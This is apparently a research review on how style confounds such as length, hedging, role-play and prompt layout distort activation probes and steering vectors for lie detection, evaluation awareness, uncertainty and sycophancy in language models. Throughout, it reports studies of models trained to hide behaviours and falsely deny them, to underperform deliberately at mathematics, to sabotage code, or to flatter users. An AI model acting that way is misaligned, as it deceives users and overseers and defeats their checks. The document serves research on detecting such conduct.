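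The cues models use to recognize tests may also change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to say whether prompts came from tests and to explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited layout or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, 60% to 66% did, and about a third mentioned a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. Such explanations may not reflect what the model computed. But when Singh and Chaudhary rewrote test prompts to look like real use, an average of 48% of the "evaluation" verdicts changed, so surface form affects many of these judgments.

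### From prompts to responses

These experiments concern the form of the prompt, whereas length, hedging and lists are habits of the model's responses, but the two may be related in the activations. Devbunova read activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Activations at that point already carry a signal about the length of the answer, and a multiple-choice question calls for a much shorter answer than most chat requests, so the standard probe may have partly detected the expected form of the reply. The leaked answers fit this explanation, because a question with its answer filled in no longer calls for one. Comparing multiple-choice questions that ask for a letter with ones that ask for an essay would test this explanation.

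A model's writing style can also make a conversation look more or less like a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models each judged transcripts of ordinary use written by all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. However, the gap remained when the judging model regenerated up to the last nine messages, so some of it may come from earlier messages or from the users' tasks. The judges answered in words, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a probe.

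Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary transcripts from the judge's own model family. When these are scarce, they standardize the scores within each group of writers, rescale them to the judge's own family, and average the two versions, giving the rescaled score a weight of 10% and the original 90%. This correction is cautious, and a group that scores 0.10 too high on average still scores 0.09 too high afterwards.

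The four-cell design also works for responses. To separate sycophancy from length, a researcher would collect long and short sycophantic answers and long and short candid ones, and train on all four. Devbunova could start from prompts that already had the right layout, but a model may rarely write short candid answers unprompted, so another model would have to create them by rewriting existing answers. If only some cells contain rewritten text, the rewriter's style becomes a cue, as R does above. The same model should therefore rewrite all four cells, and the test answers should come from a different writer and a different rewriter. Crossing the trait with length, hedging and layout takes 2⁴ = 16 cells, and some will be nearly empty, such as unhedged honest answers to uncertain questions.

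## Honesty and deception probes: hedging, role-play and length

A model that lies on instruction makes a false statement, but it also follows an order, often plays a character, and may drop its usual hedges. A probe trained on such examples can score well by detecting any of these differences from honest answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector should respond to a conflict between the statement and the model's belief. A probe that responds to something else will fail in predictable cases.

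| What the probe may respond to | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Falsehood | Honest mistakes |
| Intent to deceive | True but misleading statements |
| An instruction to lie | True answers that ignore the instruction |
| Role-play | Characters who tell the truth |
| Flat, unhedged wording | Confident true answers |
| Length | Lies and true answers of unusual length |

### Instructions to lie

Many deception probes learn from instruction pairs, a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) adapted from Zou and colleagues. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains, the researcher inserts the same factual statement as the model's response after two different system prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to be dishonest. A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt was used from the activations. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens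 of the statement, so the probe might receive activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false.

As in Nadaf's fixed-response design, the text is identical on both sides, so style can't differ. But neither side contains a lie, and the label records only which instruction the model received.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested what a deception probe learns. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a good player reports it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu added an honest or a deceptive instruction, then inserted responses that mention no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000 in two model families. Every test example came from a game that also appeared in the training data. When Jayabahu held out both the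 games and the wordings of the instructions, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies, and part of it can come from recognizing particular prompts.

When the model writes its own answers, it sometimes disobeys, so the instruction and the lie can come apart. If both instructions appear equally often, the two labels agree on this share of the rival's questions:

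agreement = ((1 − a) + b) / 2

Here a is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and b is how often it lies when told to deceive. Llama-3.1-8B had a = 0.118 and b = 0.688, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on the model's behavior in 78.5% of the examples. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed, so the labels matched in every example. When a model always obeys, its data can't show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction to lie.

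Truth probes can have the same problem. If a researcher trains a probe only on the ally's questions, the true bit is always the answer that the task calls for. With a rival the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-2-9B to deceive every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on the ally's questions then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rivals' questions. Probes trained on both kinds of question reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth.

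The larger training set varies truth and the expected answer independently, much as the four-cell design does with purpose and layout. It was also about twice the size and included labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught lying. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be picking up a copy of it from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

### Role-play

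In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) took texts that resemble deception, labelled them honest, and ran two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on them. One probe was trained on instruction pairs, and the other on short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Both used activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

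Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic statements, of answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and of lines the model recited as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36% of texts in which the model spoke as a visiting alien, paraphrased someone else's lie, or translated one. When the model spoke as a 14th-century farmer, the probe trained on scenes flagged 96% of the texts and the one trained on instruction pairs flagged 4%.

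The most useful comparison is between recital and paraphrase, because both start from the same kind of lie, such as a student's false excuse. The probes flagged the lie when the model spoke it in character, but mostly did not when the model reworded it as a writing assistant. This suggests that the probes respond to the acting. But the paraphrase that Gupta and colleagues print also surrounds the lie with ordinary assistant text, including an introduction and a closing comment. Because they averaged the probe's score over all the tokens, this text may have diluted the signal.

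False-positive rates also depend on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the calibration code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released. After they corrected it, the share of lies detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. A stress test that used the released threshold would somewhat overstate false positives.

Whether these are errors depends on what counts as lying. In "wrong answers only", the model states things that it believes to be false, so a detector of knowing falsehoods ought to flag them. Gupta and colleagues label them honest because the model isn't trying to fool anyone. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's usual answer as a lie, even in role-play, because users see the same false content either way. They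 label a medieval physician's false claims as lies, while Gupta and colleagues label the medieval farmer's as honest, so no probe could match both sets of labels.

The dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built contains 8,916 short answers from three models. For each question, the default assistant gives the true answer, and one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, gives a false one. Since the system prompt alone reveals the label, the researchers also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. They then ran eight earlier probes and a new one on both versions, and on three further tests in which the truth runs against another feature:

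- Likelihood: worked examples and a scoring rule make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a persona who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model might answer "(13)" or "[11]".

A probe that tracks the other feature instead of the truth has an AUROC below 0.5 on these tests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

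| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs (principal component) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Scenes with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
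| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes, one trained on replies to a single prompt and the other on plain facts, had scores that hardly changed when both answers followed the persona's prompt. In their training data, the prompt doesn't reveal the label. The other four probes' scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.57, as one would expect if they had partly learned to recognize the prompt. The two probes trained on instruction pairs used nearly the same data but ended up with scores of 0.438 and 0.824. They differ in fitting method, one word of the instructions and possibly layer, so the contrast pairs alone don't determine what a probe picks up.

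Every earlier probe in the table scored below chance on compliance. The choice of brackets, a trivial difference in form, affected the probes more than the arithmetic did. Instruction pairs may contribute to this confusion, because telling the truth means disobeying an instruction to lie. Leaving out the last five tokens weakens this cue.

The new probe was trained on true and false facts, their negations, and questions where the system prompt required a wrong answer. For those questions, the researchers inserted both answers and labelled them by their truth, so the true answer was the one that disobeyed the prompt and was less likely. This makes the perfect scores on those two tests unsurprising. The 0.976 with the shared prompt is more informative, although each answer there keeps its original tone. On the moon landing, the assistant cites "expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist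 finds it "obvious" that the government faked it. But the answers in the compliance test are bare numbers with no such tone, so tone alone probably doesn't explain the new probe's success.

These three confounds don't account for every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

### Expressed and actual uncertainty

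Since an honest answer sometimes needs a hedge, what matters is whether the hedge fits the model's actual uncertainty. Ji and colleagues measure the two separately. Expressed uncertainty is

1 − P(claim | answer, question)

where P is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". In practice, an LLM judge assigns the score. For actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy:

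entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers that have a given meaning. If ten answers all name the same city, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five name another, the entropy is log 2, about 0.69, even if all ten sound certain.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the doubt expressed in answers and the entropy of the answers' meanings correlated at 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, all sets of trivia questions. The method causes some of the mismatch, because a model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt, but its answers all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low. Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions.

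Even a moderate correlation is enough to mix the two in a direction. Suppose hedging and actual uncertainty have unit directions H and U at right angles, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate at r, two sets of answers that differ by g in hedging will differ by about rg in uncertainty, so their difference of means is

v = g(H + rU)

When r = 0.59, v has a cosine of 0.51 with U, even though the researcher sorted the answers only by their wording. When r = 0.05, the cosine is 0.05. Sorting by actual uncertainty gives the reverse mixture, U + rH. A direction for hedged wording can therefore work as a direction for uncertainty on TriviaQA, and vice versa, but fail on PopQA, where the two are barely correlated.

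Ji and colleagues found that their hedging directions from the three datasets had high cosines with one another, and that the TriviaQA direction also steered the model on the other two datasets. This is good evidence for a shared hedging component, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. In the example, the directions for r = 0.59 and r = 0.05 still have a cosine of 0.89.

Expressed doubt can also look like a good detector of false answers. In Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, it predicted hallucinations (false answers that the model gives as fact) with an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.534 for actual uncertainty. But Ji and colleagues don't count a refusal as a hallucination, and the model refused 37% of these questions. A score that predicts upcoming refusals would get a high AUROC here without any information about which answers are wrong.

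Hedging in ordinary answers is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. Reward models may encourage this pattern by penalizing hedges. A probe that detected only hedging would therefore be poor at finding ordinary mistakes, but it could still score well on contrast pairs in which one side hedges more.

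Ji and colleagues added their direction to activations wherever actual uncertainty exceeded expressed uncertainty. This seemed to change how readily the model answered more than it changed its factual knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, but correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. On TriviaQA, random vectors produced 3.2 points of the 4.3-point reduction, so some of the effect wasn't specific to the direction.

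*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports further support for a linear dimension of expressed uncertainty, from an experiment that strengthened 20 uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening the features more produced more doubt in answers about improbable events, but the effect for probable events was small and levelled off immediately. Because the effect depends on the content, describing doubt as a single setting is probably too simple.

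### Padding prompts to equal length

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to rule out length directly. The study mainly uses residual rank, a measure of how varied the activations are over a whole passage:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The activations form a table with one row per token. The σs are its singular values, which give its size along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. Residual rank is the share outside the top eight. It isn't a projection onto a trait direction, so the result doesn't directly apply to such projections.

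To get lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Nyoma told it that a known fact was false in a story and asked it to stay in character. The honest prompts were short, direct questions. Because longer prompts raise residual rank, Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts for 20 geography facts until the token counts matched. The average residual rank for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, but the AUROC didn't reflect this because it was already at its maximum of 1.000 and stayed there.

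Nyoma concludes that the rest of the gap comes from deception, but neutral padding matches only the number of tokens. Unlike the padded question, the lie prompt has a story, a character and an order to say something false. Repeated tokens may also have similar activations, whereas a story adds many different words. A better control would be a story of the same length and tone in which the fact is right and the character tells the truth.

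Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to this, using a game in which the model either helped a teammate or had to mislead the user. The prompts were of similar length, and the model made up its own lies. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the true answer about the same fact, across 24 facts in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Phi-3-mini. The game controls for much of the role-play, but only the deceptive condition includes an instruction to mislead.

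Nyoma also trained linear probes, which are closer to trait directions. A probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers in four other languages with an AUROC of 1.000, even after padding. Transfer between model families was less stable. When a probe was transferred from Qwen to Phi-3, padding reduced its AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma couldn't determine whether the original result had depended on length or whether the padding had disturbed Phi-3.

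Steering also hints that the direction contains role-play. When Nyoma added the difference between lies and honest answers to the activations, the small Qwen model wrote incoherent, fiction-like text, such as "Harmony" for Mercury. It produced no plausible lie for any of eight facts. A direction that mostly represents storytelling would have this effect, although a direction from the game worked no better.

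### Models with verified beliefs

Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that says one thing and demonstrably believes another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each has a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or assuming that the user is a woman, and denies it when asked. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked two kinds of belief on new tasks, such as translation into French, where some word endings can reveal which gender the model assumes.

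Three detectors that don't use the written reasoning did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they passed) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. An LLM judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the selection of responses favoured it.

For the probe trained on instruction pairs, balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the failure came from using a threshold set on ordinary chats. This probe also did badly when the model was instructed by a system prompt, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The probe trained on "Did you lie?" kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the system prompt, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training.

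On prompted lies, all the detectors improved with model capability, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models. More capable models may more clearly represent lying, the instruction to lie, or both. Tests on prompted lies can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on mostly the same hidden behaviours. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half with lies and half without, controlled it for length and number of messages, and trained their probes on up to 152,980 of them. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and either "yes" or "no" can be true or false, so the last word doesn't reveal the label. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, detected false denials with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 in five of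 eight models. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 in the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 in one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics.

In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Length, hedging and role-play in the text are unlikely to explain the separation. But training a model toward a goal may change its activations whenever the goal comes up, whether or not it lies. Testing the probe on a model that has the goal and admits it would help rule this out.

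Much of the probe's success may also come from the follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probe with a simple baseline, the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe.

In tests of sabotage by coding agents, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977, so the text contained much of the signal. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong text monitor did.

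Persona also limits what these probes can find. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, perhaps because the model doesn't hold the goal in that role. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a related limit. Its probe measures whether a model believes it is being honest, not whether its behaviour is helpful, so it can't detect a model that doesn't lie because it sincerely believes a harmful action is right.

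## Sycophancy: separating agreement, praise and correctness

Researchers want to read sycophancy from activations, but chat models also habitually agree with users, and this habit can affect the directions found for other traits. If the honest replies used to find an "honesty" direction correct the user more often than the dishonest ones, disagreement becomes part of that direction. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) cites evidence that sycophancy vectors can also change how often jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) succeed. The size of that change depends on how closely the vector aligns with the refusal direction.

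Much of the sycophancy is in place before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models on three benchmarks. After instruction tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Although reward models can favour agreement, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Part of the increase during instruction tuning is a change of tone. When users asked for personal advice, OLMo 3's base model validated their feelings in 47% of its coherent answers and the instruction-tuned version did so in 84%, compared with 19% for human writers.

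*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it moves toward what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or a needed correction. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement aren't sycophantic on their own.

### One question and four replies

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where it repeats a true one. They define sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is correct. Because there is no objective standard for deserved praise, they introduce the user as a professor who asks something very easy, so that "brilliant" is always excessive.

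The table adapts their example, in which the user states a belief about 18 − 12 and asks for the model's view.

| User's belief | Reply | Agrees | False | Praises | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | I think 18 − 12 = 5. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 6. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | I think 18 − 12 = 6. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

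A naive contrast between flattering agreement and candid correction subtracts the bottom reply's activations from the top reply's. This direction mixes agreement, falsehood and praise, and the top reply is also three words longer. The last column gives each reply's score if agreement, falsehood and praise count equally and length is ignored. A plain sycophantic reply then scores the same as a correct reply with praise. A plain "I think 18 − 12 = 6" to a user who believes the answer is 6 would score 1, higher than the candid correction, even though it is correct.

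### Three directions

To separate agreement, praise and correctness, Vennemeyer and colleagues built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple statements about topics such as cities, Spanish words and which number is larger. They varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently. Some replies contained a neutral remark instead of praise, such as "That's a passable question", so an extra sentence was a less reliable sign of praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the prompt included no user opinion.

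They studied five chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they computed the difference in mean activation between replies that showed it and all other replies, reading the activation at the end of each reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, reading it two tokens earlier reduced the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.62.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity rose somewhat again from layer 30. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The other models showed the same pattern.

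Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately. For praise this seems right, but the two kinds of agreement could share more than their low cosine suggests. Suppose that G is a direction for agreeing with the user and F is a direction for falsehood. Leaving out everything else, sycophantic agreement is G + F, genuine agreement is G, a correct disagreement is 0, and an incorrect disagreement is F. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

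sycophantic agreement direction = ⅔ (G + F)

genuine agreement direction = ⅔ (G − F)

If G and F are at right angles and have sizes g and f, the cosine between these two directions is

(g² − f²) / (g² + f²)

The cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07 as the falsehood signal, f, rises from 0.07 to 0.93 times the agreement signal, g. A single agreement direction would therefore produce the same geometry if the falsehood signal grew stronger with depth.

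F may not be an ordinary truth direction, though. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on four other types of truth generalized to one another, but not to cases where a model changed its answer to match the user's.

### How selective the steering was

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added or subtracted each direction while the model answered. In each cell below, the left number is the average change in the target behaviour across layers, and the right number is the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. Both are in percentage points.

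| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The agreement columns probably make the steering look more selective than it was. Because the models knew the answers, they started out agreeing with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Steering toward agreement in general could hardly raise genuine agreement any further, and steering toward disagreement could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. So a single agreement direction could have passed both tests.

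Both behaviours had more room to change on harder questions based on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered these figures by 4.5 and 0.2 points respectively. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9 points. These effects are small, but they are better evidence that the two directions do different things. In longer conversations with a persistent user, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. However, the model changed its position more often with either direction, by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10 more times, respectively).

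### Directions that capture agreement in general

Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better pets and whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. To get a direction, Buchan subtracted the mean activation before the model agreed from the mean before it disagreed, at the last prompt token in layer 8.

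The model initially agreed more than 90% of the time on both the sycophantic topics and correct facts. Adding twice this direction reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on the facts. A test that used only false claims would have missed the drop on correct facts, because the model already rejected claims such as a flat Earth.

Buchan then repeated part of the experiment with three prompts and the direction at single strength. The casual prompt told the model it was a friend sharing a genuine opinion, the neutral one gave it no role, and the expert one asked for an honest assessment.

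| Framing | Agreement on sycophantic topics, before → after steering | Agreement with correct facts, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Steering therefore reduced correct agreement by 30 points under the neutral framing but by only 3 under the casual one. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. The casual prompt may instead make "yes" more likely in general, so that the same amount of steering changes fewer answers. The expert framing doesn't fit this second explanation well, since it had the lowest agreement on opinions but lost only 7 points on facts. These percentages come from three factual topics with ten replies each, so the 30-point drop is about nine replies, and one topic could account for nearly all of it.

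Multiple-choice pairs can also produce a general agreement direction. Yang and colleagues extracted their direction from 450 opinion questions, half with the sycophantic answer at (A) and half at (B). In some questions, the user disagreed with a statement, so "Disagree" was the sycophantic choice. Strong steering toward "sycophancy" moved SmolLM3-3B toward "Agree" even on these questions, and the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65. On 20 open-ended prompts, the same steering raised an LLM judge's sycophancy score from 23 to about 50 out of 100, though response length may also affect the judge's scores. All 20 prompts asked the model to approve a dubious opinion, fact, plan or piece of work, so this test couldn't distinguish sycophancy from agreement.

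Yang and colleagues also scored training data with these directions. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring datasets were mathematics word problems about invented people. In one typical example, the problem is to find what a Mr. Johnson will spend on a fun day at the pool with his children, and the answer simply begins to work out the cost. They noticed many named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun" in the high-scoring data. The directions seem to track topic and tone as well, which weakens the paper's argument that instruction-tuning data contains the most sycophantic examples. The paper's benchmark results don't depend on these scores.

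### Whether the two studies conflict

Vennemeyer and colleagues found selective directions and Buchan found a general one, but they contrasted different things. Buchan compared agreement with disagreement, which gives G in the notation above, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues included true agreement among the negative examples for the sycophantic direction. Buchan's data also contained little agreement with false claims. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, and on the clearest facts the model mostly agreed with true claims and rejected false ones, so Buchan's direction may partly represent whether the user's claim is true.

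The layer could also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and in the models Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers. But steering at an early layer can't be the whole explanation, because Buchan also found a loss of correct agreement at layer 16.

One of Buchan's results seems to support a separation between sycophantic and factual agreement even at layer 8, but a difference in topic could produce the same result. The activations before the two kinds of agreement lay in subspaces with an overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data, and the steering direction lay about equally in both subspaces. The sycophantic examples were about topics such as pets and drinks, while the factual ones were about topics such as vaccines and evolution.

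*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why depth matters. Chen, Ying and colleagues used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when asked without an opinion but incorrectly after the user named a wrong answer. They copied the last token's activation from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. The opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17.

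A small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, carried the opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these heads with those from the run without an opinion cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. When Chen and colleagues moved these heads' outputs into unrelated questions, the effect was about a fifth as large as when they moved outputs from later heads that retrieve the answer. They infer that the early heads mainly point to the option the user prefers and don't carry the answer itself.

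Such a pointer would probably be the same whether or not the user is right. True and false agreement would then look alike in early layers and separate once the model retrieves its own answer, as Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. An early direction built from all agreements would be general, as Buchan's was. So the two studies are compatible, and the mechanism fits a shared agreement signal better than two separate processes. However, Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so it is still a guess that the same heads carry correct ones.

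Their other results suggest that even sycophantic agreement has more than one source. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming an alternative, just four of the ten most important early heads were the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Post-training strengthened the opinion signal. The ten strongest early heads had more than twice their effect in the base model, while the later answer-retrieving heads had barely changed.

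Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report a possible counterexample in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They steered Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy with a standard vector and, separately, with vectors for the roles of skeptic and judge. With each vector, the model gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones. But the grader checked whether the fact appeared in the reply, not whether the model agreed with the user. A reply that opened with "I must respectfully disagree" and then restated the user's true claim would have passed, so the test could have missed the kind of loss that Buchan measured.

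### The minimum test

A sycophancy direction should at least score agreement with a false claim above agreement with a true one when the replies are equally warm and equally long. Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs that meet this condition in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. For example, the user says that someone served in the US Army in one version and in the Marine Corps in the other, and the assistant gives the same agreeing reply to both. Only the truth of the user's claim differs, so a direction that merely detects false claims would also pass. The model must also know the fact, because otherwise its agreement may be an honest mistake.

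Three control replies cover these alternatives. Each shares one feature with the sycophantic reply, in which the user believes the answer is 5 and the model gives that answer.

| User's belief | Reply | What the direction may track if this reply scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | I think 18 − 12 = 6. | Agreement |
| 6 | I think 18 − 12 = 5. | A false reply |
| 5 | I think 18 − 12 = 6. | A false claim by the user |

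To check whether praise affects the reading, a researcher can add the same compliment to all four replies, then replace it with a neutral remark of the same length. Neither change should alter how the replies rank on sycophancy, and the compliment shouldn't make a correct reply score as high as a sycophantic one.

A sycophancy probe needs a separate AUROC for distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on data from Vennemeyer and colleagues and includes genuine agreements as 29% of the negative examples. Even with this sensible precaution, a high overall AUROC can hide a failure to distinguish the two. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negatives that disagree and tie with the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. On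 the agreeing replies alone, the same probe would score 0.5.

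## Steering with a direction and judging the text without rewarding length

Because a high AUROC can come from style alone, researchers usually also test a trait direction by steering with it and having an LLM judge score the text for the trait. This test can mislead because the direction may change style as well as the trait, and the judge may give certain styles higher scores. Suppose a "sycophancy" vector mostly makes answers longer, and the judge gives longer answers higher sycophancy scores. Stronger steering then raises the score even if the model agrees with users no more often.

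### What steering changes besides the trait

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering changes besides the behaviour it targets. They steered three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on 11 datasets of two-option questions about behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two options, and they applied it at four positive and four negative strengths.

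An LLM judge first compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered texts and labeled their differences. One person merged the resulting 1,028 labels into 26 dimensions, such as formality, reasoning depth and use of evidence. The judge then scored every text on each dimension as 0 (absent), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong). A human scored 120 pairs in the same way, and the researchers kept the 15 dimensions on which the human and the judge agreed well enough about the direction of change. They dropped hedging because its agreement score was 0.34, below the cutoff of 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study therefore has no result for hedging, one of the main style confounds. Low agreement may also affect other studies that rely on a judge to detect hedges.

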